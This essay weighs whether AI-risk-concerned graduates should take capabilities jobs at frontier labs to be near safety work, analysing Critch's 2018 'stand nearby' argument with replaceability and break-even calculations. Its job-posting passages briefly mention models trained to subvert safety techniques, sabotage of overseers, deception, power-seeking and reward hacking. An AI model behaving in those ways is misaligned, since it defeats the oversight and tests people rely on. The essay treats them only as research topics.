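# Should junior researchers take AI capabilities jobs to be near safety work? The "stand nearby" argument and the evidence

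## The jobs in question and the advice to take them

Some people who work in artificial intelligence, or hope to, believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, such as mass death or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Many of them want jobs that would make this less likely. The obvious employers are the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs employ some people to reduce the danger and many more to build and sell the systems. Advisers sometimes tell worried people to join a frontier lab even in an ordinary job building AI systems, so that somebody who cares about safety is present when decisions about it come up. In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that this is bad general advice.

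Suppose a machine learning graduate who thinks the danger from AI is real applies to the safety teams of two labs and gets no offer from either. One of the labs then offers her a place on the team that makes its model training faster and more reliable. This is plausible, since the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours says in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that it has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who had applied for risk-reducing ones. Its general answer to whether people should take such jobs is "it's complicated".

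### What the jobs consist of

Capabilities work is research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems more capable. Much of it concerns training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, a very large network learns from an enormous amount of data to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, receives a score, and shifts towards behaviour that scored well.

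The graduate's offer resembles Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*. That engineer traces hardware and networking faults, runs experiments to shorten each training step, adds features such as the ability to handle longer documents, and is on call when a new model launches, including evenings and weekends. Anthropic hopes applicants care about "responsible scaling" but lists no safety task among the duties. OpenAI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* is a job at the reinforcement-learning stage, on the team that produced o1 and o3, models that work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra* is a third type of job, in which the engineer keeps the largest reinforcement-learning runs going quickly and without interruption.

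Safety work is work aimed mainly at reducing catastrophic risk from AI. It includes alignment research (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), tests for dangerous capabilities, security against theft, and safety policy. One sample project for Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is to train language models to subvert the company's own safety techniques and see how well they succeed. At OpenAI, the *Researcher, Misalignment Research* builds demonstrations of how a system could go badly wrong and turns them into repeatable tests, for instance for deception or power-seeking. The company's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* prepares for AI systems that speed up AI development, and might test whether monitoring still catches misbehaviour by a model more capable than its overseers, or prototype ways to verify that developers are keeping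 a future safety agreement.

OpenAI offers the same base salary, $295,000 to $445,000, for the reasoning post and the misalignment post. It offers more for the self-improvement post, $380,000 to $500,000. A graduate who could choose freely between these teams would not have to give up salary to work on safety.

She has trouble getting into safety work because safety teams are small and the work attracts many people who care about it. In its 2025 review of technical safety research, Arb Research estimated that 5 to 50 full-time equivalents across all organisations work on AI control, the attempt to get useful work from a model that may be trying to sabotage its overseers. Arb warns that its results are off by an unknown factor because it used only public information. In June 2026, OpenAI alone was advertising 785 jobs, from data-centre design to sales. This is a loose comparison between staff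 in one research area and vacancies at one company, and neither figure includes applicants.

Experience requirements further limit who can get these jobs. For its misalignment role, OpenAI wants at least four years in security research, adversarial testing or a related field. For its alignment science role, Anthropic asks for "significant" experience in software, machine-learning or research engineering, but only some familiarity with safety research. OpenAI treats earlier work in the field as a bonus for its self-improvement role. Still, a new graduate competes with people who have done the work before. 80,000 Hours describes many safety roles as very hard to fill because they demand so much skill and sometimes many years of practice.

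### Why people dispute the boundary

The definitions above classify capabilities work by its effect and safety work by its aim, so the same job can be both. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. To change that, developers have the model write several answers to a request and ask people which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these comparisons to predict what people will like. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers don't have to write down a formula for good behaviour, which is a large part of the method's appeal to alignment researchers. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) explains that he worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017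 to 2020 as groundwork for harder techniques, in which AI systems would help people judge answers they cannot easily judge alone.

RLHF made models easier to direct, and it also made them better products. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that this "alignment training" raised performance on almost all of its language evaluations and was compatible with specialised training in programming. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported that the method made a model more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did, at modest cost next to pretraining. OpenAI's researchers took this as good news for safety because RLHF has a low "alignment tax", meaning that a developer gives up little money or performance by using it and so has little reason to skip it.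 Someone who wants AI progress to slow down may worry about the same result, because it suggests that RLHF is a cheap way to make AI much more useful and therefore more profitable.

People still disagree about whether RLHF sped up AI progress. Christiano argues that researchers could not study the deeper failures of such training until someone had built the simple version, and that safety researchers are too small a share of the field to account for much of its progress. In a later footnote, he guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The first commenter under the essay disagreed sharply. He wrote that ChatGPT differed from the older GPT-3 in little except RLHF, and that by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, it did as much for capabilities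 as something like $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was conversational and easy to access, and that ordinary training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect.

The two papers from 2022 cannot settle this, because they measure what RLHF does to a model. Christiano and his critic disagree about what the industry would have done without RLHF, and when. The figures they give are both guesses, and Christiano calls his own a wild guess.

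Other alignment techniques besides RLHF can also advance capabilities. Richard Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, points out that methods for catching a model's errors can also produce cleaner training data, and that techniques for inspecting a network's internal workings can also draw more capable behaviour out of it. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how hard alignment will be. Ngo would replace the two categories, alignment and capabilities, with a spectrum. Work is closer to the alignment end the more it focuses on rare worst-case failures rather than average performance, and on understanding what happens inside a network rather than how it behaves from outside. Making models larger is at the capabilities end, and RLHF is somewhere between. In his view, most commercial machine learning doesn't belong on the spectrum, because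 it improves performance at narrow tasks and will not generalise very far.

The effect of a technique also depends on who uses it. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* makes this point about alignment research in general. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, one expert says that even a pure gain in safety can add to the danger if it encourages a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back as too risky.

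Some job postings describe work that serves both safety and capabilities. In Anthropic's *Senior Research Scientist, Reward Models*, the hire improves RLHF and looks for reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Anthropic wants the results to improve "both model capabilities and safety". OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* is a safety post, but the team puts promising methods for honesty and instruction-following straight into the models that OpenAI deploys. OpenAI lists its reasoning job under "RL Capabilities" while telling applicants that they will advance "alignment and capabilities". Such wording may fairly describe mixed work, or it may be safetywashing, which means presenting work or a company as improving safety when it mainly advances capabilities or reputation. An applicant cannot tell which from the wording and would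 have to ask how the team spends its time.

The graduate's own offer is much less ambiguous. The work is to make pretraining faster and more reliable, which is close to the capabilities end of Ngo's spectrum. Another expert in *Anonymous advice* names efficiency in training large models as the biggest category of work likely to bring general AI sooner. Any good reason for her to accept must be something other than the direct effect of the work.

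### Four reasons to accept

People who recommend these jobs usually cite one or more of four benefits: learning, moving to a safety team later, helping a lab that is more careful than its rivals, and influencing colleagues and decisions. They weigh these against the harm of advancing capabilities, which depends largely on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if the researcher declined. Hiring her adds little to the lab's progress if the runner-up is nearly as good, but it adds more if a shortage of skilled people is holding the lab back.

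The most common reason given to beginners for taking these jobs is that they will learn. Learning is part of career capital, which means the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that make a person's later work more effective. 80,000 Hours judged in 2023 that career capital was probably the largest effect of a job at a leading lab for someone early in a career, larger than any direct good or harm. Anthropic advertises "extraordinary learning opportunities" in its pretraining job listing, since few other employers run training on that scale. In the same passage, it tells applicants that the institutional knowledge they build up is hard to transfer, which gives them a reason to stay but may make the job less useful to anyone who plans to take that knowledge elsewhere.

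A separate hope, often held alongside the first, is to move to a safety team later. The graduate would take the capabilities job available to her and change teams once she had a record inside the company. An expert in *Anonymous advice* suggests raising this before accepting the job, because a new employee can often steer a role towards safety projects. The same expert has also seen people settle into comfortable capabilities jobs with regular promotions and never quite get round to safety.

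Part of that danger is value drift, a change in someone's aims or beliefs caused by their surroundings rather than by arguments they would have accepted beforehand. Another respondent describes how this might happen. A person joins a lab to learn skills, befriends researchers there, comes to admire the systems, and ends up agreeing that people exaggerate the risk, without ever hearing an argument that would have persuaded them at the start.

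Ordinary work at a lab might also reduce risk by helping that lab succeed, if it is more careful than its rivals, even when the work has nothing to do with safety. Holden Karnofsky makes the case for this in Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century*. (He co-founded a large funder of AI safety work and is married to Anthropic's president.) A careful company at the front of the field could test its systems for signs of danger and warn the world, make deals with other developers, or lobby for binding standards with the authority of a leader. Karnofsky concedes that it may be very hard to be both careful and successful. Race dynamics make it hard, because developers who fear that rivals will get ahead are under pressure to move faster and take less care. One of the experts in *Anonymous advice* rejects this reasoning and calls those who speed up "friendly" developers extremely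 irresponsible. Anyone who relies on this argument needs to be right about which lab is the careful one, and safetywashing makes that harder to judge.

Finally, a worried engineer might hope to have influence by raising concerns in meetings, shifting what her colleagues regard as normal, and being in the building when managers decide whether to release a model. In *Anonymous advice*, one expert describes employees as part of an organisation's "conscience" and suggests they spend at least 95 percent of their working time doing the job well and the rest questioning what the company does. Another believes that much of the value of AI safety researchers already comes from their influence on the people around them rather than from their research. A third would support taking a capabilities job to lobby for safety work if the post were very senior, but would oppose it if the post were junior.

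Critch directed his argument mainly at the weakest and most common form of this hope of influence, "standing nearby", which means holding a job without safety duties at a lab in the belief that a concerned person's presence makes its technology safer. The belief can spread from the employee to everyone who knows that such employees exist. This creates a false sense of security, in which people assume that someone is dealing with a danger because concerned people are present, when little relevant work is going on. The graduate's plan depends on her presence changing something at the lab if she takes the pretraining job to stand nearby, but not if she takes it for two years to learn and then leaves for a safety team elsewhere.

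## The 2018 "stand nearby" argument, step by step

Critch made his case against standing nearby in an email thread. With his permission, Rob Bensinger posted it on 12 May 2018 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, under the title *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster.) Critch was then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. His text is little more than a thousand words long. He reports no data and draws on his experience of researchers in other fields.

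Critch begins by saying he isn't worried that a concerned newcomer will push capabilities forward a little and so do a little harm, or that she will try to change the company's culture, fail, and end up discouraged. On the first point he differs from the experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* who object to capabilities jobs because the work brings dangerous AI closer. If the graduate with the pretraining offer shows that the runner-up would have done the job just as well, that answers the experts' objection but not Critch's.

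### From worry to reassurance

Critch's fear starts with a concerned person whose job has nothing to do with her concern. He expects the pressure of that position to make her start pretending, to herself or to other people, that her work is "relevant to safety". The graduate might tell herself that reliable training runs make models more predictable, or that a lab with faster training has more time left for testing. Either could be true, but she would have a motive to believe it even if it were false.

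If many people do this, companies and departments fill with people who say they care about safety. This creates a false sense of security, because all the company really has is what Critch calls "simmering concerns and concomitant rationalizations". An excuse that would mislead hardly anyone if one engineer held it privately can mislead a whole department when each member hears it from colleagues she respects.

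Critch writes, in a single sentence, that just standing nearby doesn't help unless the person is doing technical safety research. He doesn't argue for this separately, although the rest of his argument depends on it. If concerned people made a lab much safer simply by working there, the sense of security would not be false.

He also says that familiarity adds to the reassurance, and names the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like something more after repeated contact with it. He doesn't say who becomes familiar with what. He may mean that employees get comfortable with systems they handle every day, or that outsiders get used to hearing that worried people work at the labs. He also doesn't explain why liking something would lead people to judge it safe.

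Critch's last claim is that the "stand nearby" attitude worsens the race by leading people to create new competitors in different places, where they can exercise their "Stand Nearby powers". If a good person's presence makes the technology safer, it seems desirable to have good people wherever companies build it, and someone who sees no suitable lab has a reason to start one.

So he does object to speeding up AI, but his concern is new labs, each of which gives every existing lab another rival. That is a larger effect than the small advance he set aside, where one more engineer adds a little to one lab's progress. The objection also applies to far fewer people, because a graduate who joins an established lab hasn't founded one. She would share in the harm if she joined a new company, or if her example helped someone else justify starting one.

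### Tree roots, voting theorems and a test

Critch says he has already seen this pattern among people who worry about climate change and nuclear war. Some environmentalists tell themselves they are working on climate change while studying the roots of a fairly arbitrary species of tree, in an ecosystem so particular that the results won't carry over to anything useful. Some political scientists who worry about nuclear war spend their time on a minor generalisation of an edge case of a voting theorem. When he asks, they say they don't expect anyone to use it.

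His low opinion of such work comes mainly from what the researchers tell him when he asks how it is likely to have an effect. Some say, in effect, "I'm not sure, but it seems relevant somehow". Others say their result might help with one thing, which might help with another, which might help with climate change, and add that it isn't their job to defend the relevance of what they do.

He contrasts them with scientists who seem to have made a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that multiplies guesses for the factors that make up an unknown quantity. Some climate scientists appear to have estimated their own chance of soon discovering a bacterium that could safely remove excess carbon from the atmosphere. Some political scientists work backwards from a particular geopolitical outcome to what the world would need to reach it.

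Critch is happy for society to fund the study of tree roots as intellectual freedom and development, provided nobody calls it climate change prevention. He thinks calling it that makes people lose track of which problems somebody is seriously trying to solve.

The graduate can put her own plan through the same test. Suppose she guesses that there is a 50 percent chance her lab will face a close decision about a dangerous release while she works there, a 4 percent chance that the managers ask for her view, and a 5 percent chance that her view changes the decision. These invented figures give 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one chance in a thousand. That could still be worth having if the decision affects millions of lives, so her plan can pass the test with a small number, as long as she can explain how the job could lead to the outcome. Writing down the steps also helps her see which is weakest.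 For a junior engineer, it is probably being asked for her view.

A person who wants a particular answer can also rationalise with numbers, by nudging each guess upwards. The test also disadvantages exploratory research, because nobody can predict how some useful discoveries will matter. Critch would presumably reply that exploratory researchers should say they are exploring. That seems fair for tree roots, but less so in a young field like AI safety, where researchers may have good reasons to pursue an idea long before they can estimate its effect. His evidence is also thin, since he does not report how many people he asked or whether those with estimates later achieved more than those without.

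### Advice for advisers and advice for the graduate

Critch's criticism is about what advisers should tell people in general, and he attacks the slogan "do AI yourself, so you're around to help make it safe". He explicitly says that he does not mean this as a warning against capabilities jobs. He tells an individual who is worried about AI and considering a career in AI research that he does not wish to discourage her from capabilities research. His opening sentence also exempts very junior researchers who use general AI research to improve their skills until they can contribute to safety.

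He treats the two cases differently because of the social pressures that advice creates. An adviser who gives a hundred people the slogan also gives them a respectable-sounding justification that none of them had to work out or check. Someone thinking about her own case can at least ask what she expects to learn and whether her story about the job is true.

The two are harder to separate than Critch suggests, though. Individuals rationalise too, and an outsider couldn't tell whether advisers sent a department full of concerned people or each of them decided alone. Critch would change the reason people give for taking the job. If the graduate took the pretraining post and said she was there to learn, she would largely escape his criticism while having the same effect on the lab's progress. His argument gives her more guidance on how to describe the job honestly than on whether to accept it.

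He recommends that individuals take two steps. First, the newcomer gets into a good graduate school for AI research and concentrates on whatever most improves her own understanding of safety. She shouldn't worry yet about contributing, because what she needs to learn may be quite different from what the field needs next. Her early papers are justified if they fill gaps in her own understanding. Once she has learned enough to contribute, she turns directly to safety research that other people might find useful and starts to think about the social effects of her results.

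Critch doesn't say how a junior researcher will know when she has learned enough. "I'm still learning" can become as comfortable an excuse as "my work is relevant to safety", and people in well-paid jobs always have more to learn. She could guard against this by writing down, before she starts, which skills she wants and when she will move on.

The first step also assumes a university, and the field has changed since 2018. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that less than a decade ago, training a language model took only a handful of graphics processors, which an academic could afford. A student who wants experience with the largest training runs now has to get it at one of the few companies that do them. This makes the lab job a better place to learn some skills than it was when Critch wrote. But a lab hires her to do its work, so she loses some of the freedom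 to fill the gaps in her own understanding, which was his reason for recommending graduate school.

She would also earn much less as a student. Commenters on Critch's text noted that good universities in the United States and continental Europe usually pay doctoral students, and one cited an unusually generous Swiss example of $40,000 a year. Even that is less than a seventh of the lowest base salary OpenAI advertises for its reasoning position. The positions differ in seniority and the figures are years apart, but a gap this large could tempt someone to call a well-paid job a safety job.

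Critch made another suggestion that year, which the LessWrong writer Raemon reported in *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, a summary of several conversations with him. According to Raemon, Critch said that anyone who had saved enough to live comfortably for three years should quit their job, study the AI landscape full-time, work out what to do, and do it. An edit to the write-up explains that the study might take six months to two years, and that the rest of the money is there to prevent worry. The graduate could take the pretraining job to build up those savings, a financial reason that wouldn't require her to believe that her presence made the lab safer.

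### What a person nearby can do

The claim that standing nearby "doesn't help" could mean that a person who only does her ordinary job will not make the lab safer, which is close to true by definition. It could also mean that nobody outside technical safety research makes the lab safer. Critch's sentence implies the second, much stronger claim, but the word "just" makes it sound as obvious as the first.

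The stronger claim leaves out several things an ordinary engineer can do. She knows when a training run starts and what went wrong in the last one, and she can tell the safety team if a manager plans to skip a test. If she stays and gets promoted, she may take part in release decisions. Each time the team plans a new model, she can ask who has checked it for dangerous capabilities. In an extreme case, she can take evidence to a regulator or the press. None of this is technical safety research, and some of it is possible only for an insider.

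*Devil's Advocate*, another post from the same community, argues for joining on similar grounds. It claims that AI capabilities already have enough momentum to keep growing, so thoughtful people should consider the strongest teams and be "a voice of reason in the room". This argument depends on whether marginal improvements at the lab can matter. Someone who thinks a company's whole approach is doomed should expect an extra conscientious employee to change nothing.

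All these routes require the engineer to act on the opportunities her presence gives her, and doing so will sometimes hurt her career. Critch's worry about rationalisation applies here too, because someone who has persuaded herself that her everyday work already helps with safety has less reason to risk her position by objecting. So his sentence is too strong as it stands, but people who take a job to stand nearby may still be less likely than they expect to use the influence it gives them. Logic alone can't settle whether this is true, because it depends on how such people behave in practice.

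It is also odd that Critch makes an exception only for *technical* safety research. A security engineer can stop thieves from copying a dangerous model, and a policy specialist can draft the rule that forces a company to delay a release. Both could explain in a sentence or two how their work reduces danger, which some alignment researchers would struggle to do. Perhaps Critch left them out because the email was about research careers. He knew that other skills were needed. In Raemon's summary, he complains that he can't delegate complicated assignments because so few people understand both the technical theory and the politics between organisations.

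A better exception would cover anyone whose duties include reducing the danger, whatever their profession. It would also hold technical safety researchers to the same test as everyone else. A researcher can spend years on a safety team working on a problem she chose because it was interesting, and tell the same kind of story about it as the people with the tree roots and the voting theorem.

### Who has to be deceived

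A false sense of security does harm only if it leads someone to neglect something useful. Critch says concerned employees may mislead themselves or others, but he doesn't specify which others. This matters because each group would neglect something different.

If the graduate deceives only herself, the loss is whatever she would otherwise have done for safety, such as reapplying to a safety team. Her managers could do more damage if they decided that a company full of conscientious engineers needed fewer safety researchers. Outside the company, a donor might fund a different cause, or a talented student might choose another problem, because safety seemed to have plenty of people working on it. These cases are closest to Critch's remark about losing track of the world's research gaps. Officials might also put off regulation because the labs seemed to be run responsibly.

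The graduate can prevent some of this by telling people that she makes training faster and that nobody on her team works on safety, which gives them no reason to relax. Her presence might even alarm outsiders, who may well conclude that the danger is real if they learn that the people building a technology are afraid of it. Critch considers only the reassuring effect, and gives no evidence that it is larger than the alarming one. Even in his own comparisons, he doesn't claim that governments did less about climate change because somebody was studying tree roots.

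Even if she is candid in what she says herself, a company can still point to its many safety-minded employees when it recruits or talks to politicians, without her permission. That would be safetywashing, and she might contribute to it just by working there.

### Replies under the post

The first reply under the post questioned whether capabilities and safety research are as separate as Critch implied. The commenter gave the example of data efficiency, a mainstream research topic that involves getting a model to learn more from fewer examples. As far as the commenter knew, it wasn't on any safety agenda. But developers may need to collect a great many examples to teach an AI system what people value, and in a race they might be tempted to cut corners. A system that learned from fewer examples would reduce that temptation.

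The commenter wasn't sure that safety researchers should therefore work on data efficiency, and preferred a broader strategy of finding and promoting capabilities that safe AI needs and dangerous AI doesn't. The commenter compared this to persuading programmers in the 1980s to give up C, whose way of storing text led to many security flaws, and suggested that someone could make a table of rival machine learning approaches, check each against the properties that safety requires, and promote the most promising one. Another commenter replied that most entries in the table would be "no" or "maybe if we did more research", which is why safety researchers were still looking for any approach that might work.

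The discussion then moved to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a model to make mistakes. One participant cited research suggesting that a model's vulnerability to these inputs is closely tied to its ordinary error rate. If so, reducing ordinary errors, a standard capabilities goal, also makes the model safer, and work on the vulnerability also makes it more capable.

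These replies show that people can have a safety reason for doing capabilities work. They aren't a defense of standing nearby, because the benefit in the commenter's example comes from the research itself. Critch is also suspicious of chains like the one in this example, where efficiency might help with learning values, which might help a developer in a hurry. To pass his test, a researcher would have to estimate how likely each link is and subtract the harm from making every other AI system more efficient. The commenter admits to being uncertain, which is much closer to what Critch wants than a confident claim of relevance would be.

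Another reply defended people who don't plan so carefully. The commenter supposed that 20 percent of the people in a field make 80 percent of the important advances, and that the same split applies again within that group. The most strategic 4 percent of the field would then make 64 percent of the advances, and everyone else would make the other 36 percent. A field that admits only strategic thinkers would lose that 36 percent, and a field that grows as fast as it can will pick up some strategic thinkers along the way.

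The percentages are assumptions, but even taken at face value they give Critch's argument some support. The strategic 4% of the workforce produces 64% of the progress, and the other 96% produces 36%, so one strategic person is worth about 43 others (64 ÷ 4 = 16, against 36 ÷ 96 = 0.375). If 43 unstrategic recruits make a problem look so well staffed that one strategic person goes elsewhere, the field has gained nothing. The commenter's model counts the recruits' output but leaves out this loss, which is what worries Critch. The model also describes growth in a safety field, while the slogan Critch criticises encourages people to go into capabilities work.

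A third commenter objected to Critch's advice to spend the early years in "consume" mode, learning more than producing. The commenter wrote that some people are excellent at absorbing material but get completely lost when they have to find and study a problem nobody has written about, and that they learn how to do research only by doing it. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Critch calls his first step "learn by doing" and says a person may learn by producing things of little value to others. He wants her to avoid claiming that those things benefit safety. Still, a student who never offers her work to safety researchers as a contribution may miss criticism that would help her judge whether she is ready for the second step.

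### What Critch has written since

Only one sentence of the 2018 text is about competition, but competition became central to Critch's thinking about AI risk. In a later Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he discussed a paper he wrote with David Krueger. He said existential risk was most likely to come from the side effects of many AI systems and their backers competing where ordinary business incentives do not cover safety. On that view, people who start new labs in order to stand nearby are a bigger problem than his brief mention of them suggests.

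Critch also became less willing to assume that technical safety research is safe, and he argued against that assumption in June 2024 in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*. In a comment under the essay, he adds that without a model of how individuals, businesses and governments will use purely technical research, nobody can adequately check whether it will help people. He had exempted safety researchers from his earlier question about relevance, but by this argument a safety researcher at a frontier lab has to ask what the company will do with her results, just as the graduate on the pretraining team does.

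Critch's own career has moved towards work that the 2018 exception would not cover. He now runs a company that uses AI tools to collect patients' medical records and research their health questions. In his comments he says that people must keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction, and that they still have influence over the healthcare industry as its customers. He expects work that combines technology with social change, such as launching products, to matter more than purely technical or purely legislative work. He does reason backwards from an outcome, as he recommended in 2018, though his argument needs many steps to connect medical records to human survival.

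Critch's estimates in the same comments raise a timing problem for his two-step path. He puts the chance of human extinction by 2050 at around 85 percent. That includes about a 28 percent chance that developments before 2030 will make extinction inevitable through a loss of control over AI. These are personal estimates, and many researchers would give much lower ones. But a student who accepted them and began a five-year doctorate in autumn 2026 would not finish until 2031, so she would have to start contributing well before finishing to affect that part of the risk.

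## Models of one more employee and one more competitor

Critch set aside the small push that one extra engineer gives to AI progress but worried about extra companies. He gave no numbers for either judgment. Others have tried to supply some, using rough calculations for the extra engineer and formal models of a race for the extra company.

### Whether someone else would do the job

The graduate's simplest defence is replaceability. She can argue that the lab will fill the pretraining post whatever she decides, so taking it gives her career capital and does almost no harm.

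80,000 Hours gives this argument little weight. In its review of lab jobs, it argues that although hiring rounds are imperfect, an offer is still evidence that she would do the work better than the next person. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the labs are short of talent, so one more capable applicant increases the total work they do. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to count for much. If she thinks the work is harmful, it sees a strong common-sense case against doing it, even if someone else would.

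Whether the lab is short of posts or of candidates matters more than how much better the graduate is than the runner-up. If the number of posts is fixed and she is a tenth more productive than the runner-up, hiring her adds the equivalent of a tenth of an engineer. If the lab would hire both of them, she adds a whole engineer. If the lab hires only her, the runner-up may take a job at another AI company and displace a third person, who displaces a fourth, until somebody leaves the field or fills a post that would have stayed empty. If the chain ends with someone filling such a post, the field has grown by one worker, even though the graduate's own lab gained very little.

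Replaceability applies to safety jobs too. If a safety team has many strong applicants, someone who joins it later adds only the difference between her work and what the next applicant would have done. So replaceability favours the graduate's plan only if capabilities engineers are easier to replace than safety researchers, and a talent shortage at the labs is evidence against that.

### One six-thousandth of a field

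One expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* estimated a single person's contribution at 1/6,000, because about 6,000 authors attended the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The expert thought this was small compared with the good a safety-minded person could do by learning from another part of the field, perhaps leading it, and shaping an organisation's norms. The expert also believed that faster progress today reduces safety only a little, and said the argument doesn't apply to big actors such as labs and funders.

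The fraction is a share of people, which may be very different from a share of progress. NeurIPS authors include many academics whose work has little to do with the largest models, and the count leaves out lab engineers who never publish. Another expert in the collection objects that AI is a small field where talent is extremely concentrated, and that the top researchers and engineers each account for a large amount of the total progress. If 600 of the 6,000 produced 90 percent of the progress, each of them would count for nine average authors, and each of the others for about a ninth of one.

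A newcomer probably belongs to the larger group, which would make 1/6,000 an overestimate for her. But frontier labs are very selective about ability, and the graduate's job is to make large training runs more efficient, where one good idea can be used in every later model. She can't know in advance which group she will be in.

A third expert thinks that what a junior person learns at a lab probably does more good than her work there does harm. The expert would probably disagree if a month of faster capabilities progress did much more harm than a month of alignment progress did good. Estimates of the net effect depend heavily on that comparison.

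### A break-even calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people do capabilities work and 1,000 do safety work. Each extra person adds less than the one before, because people duplicate each other's ideas and compete for the same computers. An elasticity of 0.3 allows for this, meaning that a workforce 1 percent larger works 0.3 percent faster. The value is a guess, but it fits one made by a commenter in a LessWrong discussion of capabilities research, who supposed that losing a fifth of the researchers would slow AI by 5 to 10 percent. That implies an elasticity of roughly 0.2 to 0.5.

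Adding one capabilities worker makes that workforce 0.01 percent larger and speeds up capabilities progress by 0.003 percent. Over a year of 8,760 hours, that brings progress forward by 0.26 hours, or about 16 minutes. Adding one worker to the smaller safety workforce makes it 0.1 percent larger and adds about 2.6 hours of safety progress over a year.

The graduate plans to spend two years on capabilities and then, with some probability p, eight years on safety. The capabilities work loses about 32 minutes, and the safety work, if it happens, gains 21 hours of safety progress. If losing an hour is as bad as gaining an hour of safety progress is good, she breaks even when p is 2.5 percent.

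The elasticity and the number of hours in a year both drop out, as long as the elasticity is the same in the two fields. What remains is

p = (capabilities years ÷ safety years) × (safety workers ÷ capabilities workers) × w × k

Here w is the harm of an hour lost relative to the value of an hour of safety progress. The last factor, k, is her productivity in the capabilities job, measured in average workers, relative to her later productivity in safety. If w and k are both 1, the formula gives 2/8 × 1,000/10,000, or 2.5 percent.

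| Assumption changed | Chance of moving to safety needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| An hour lost weighs ten times as much | 25% |
| She joins a group whose members each count for ten capabilities workers | 25% |
| Both of these | No probability is high enough |
| 6,000 capabilities workers instead of 10,000 | 4.2% |
| She has a 20% chance of ten years in safety without the lab job | 27.5% |
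| The same, but lab training doubles her later safety output | 14% |

The weight w has no agreed value. One of the anonymous experts argues that capabilities work uses up time that nobody can replace. The expert's example is a safety problem that would take 20 years to solve without artificial general intelligence (AGI) to study, and ten years with it. If humanity has only five years between inventing AGI and someone destroying the world with it, researchers can do half the work in that period. The other half would take ten years of work before AGI is invented, and in that situation each hour of acceleration is very harmful.

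Other experts in the collection mention effects that lower w. If powerful AI comes sooner, fewer companies may be able to build it at the critical moment. Spending more on large models now could also make later growth more gradual and give researchers more time with nearly dangerous systems.

The NeurIPS figure for the size of the capabilities field is an actual count, although of the wrong people. Using it in place of 10,000 raises the threshold to 4.2 percent. The size of the safety field depends on what one includes. Arb Research estimates that AI control has 5 to 50 full-time equivalents, so one newcomer would enlarge that area by at least 2 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for a field of 1,000. But an hour of progress in one research area is worth less than an hour of progress across all of safety, so the control figure can't simply replace the 1,000.

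The sixth row of the table makes the largest practical difference. The sum should count safety work as a benefit of the lab job only if she would not have done it anyway. If she has a 20 percent chance of getting into safety directly and staying for ten years, the lab route has to give her a 27.5 percent chance of moving there after two years to be as good. Once her direct chance passes 78 percent, the lab route can't be the better choice unless it makes her better at the later work. The learning argument therefore depends on the skills being useful in safety work and on her really intending to leave.

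Someone who takes the job to stand nearby produces no benefit in this calculation, because she never moves to safety work and p is therefore zero. Each year she stays adds another 16 minutes of harm, and her influence on the lab would have to make up for all of it.

### A threshold from a comment thread

Joe Rogero's June 2025 post *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* tells software engineers to refuse such jobs. In the comments, two readers argued over a different break-even point. One said that if the labs had even a 20 percent chance of building a superintelligence that shares human aims, raising it to 20.01 percent would be an incredible achievement. The other replied with a hypothetical in which alignment researchers at nonprofits, given enough time, would have an 80 percent chance of solving the problem. In that case, if the new hire also speeds up the lab and this lowers the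 nonprofits' chance by at least 0.0025 percentage points, the hire has done net harm.

The commenter doesn't explain the 0.0025 figure, but it follows if the two efforts are independent and success by either is enough. A gain at the lab then helps only in the 20 percent of cases where the nonprofits fail, so it adds 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 points. A loss at the nonprofits hurts only in the 80 percent of cases where the lab fails, so it subtracts 0.0025 × 0.8 = 0.002 points. The commenter is implicitly treating one point of nonprofit success as worth four points of lab success.

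That ratio depends on assumptions many people would reject. The estimate for the nonprofits applies "given enough time," which they may not get. If their chance in the time they actually have is 20 percent, the two weights are equal and the threshold rises to 0.01 points. The ratio also assumes that somebody will use what the nonprofits discover. If the original 80 percent stands but the labs would adopt a nonprofit's solution only half the time, the threshold is 0.015 points, six times the commenter's figure.

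Both sides also assume a remarkably influential employee. An average capabilities worker, who brings AI forward by 16 minutes a year, could lower the nonprofits' odds by 0.0025 points in a year only if bringing AI forward by a full year lowered them by 83 points, which is more than the odds they start with. An average safety worker could raise the lab's odds by 0.01 points in a year only if a full year of extra safety progress raised them by 33 points. The commenters were also discussing people who join to work on alignment, whereas the graduate would add to the acceleration without producing alignment results to offset it.

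### When AI does much of the research

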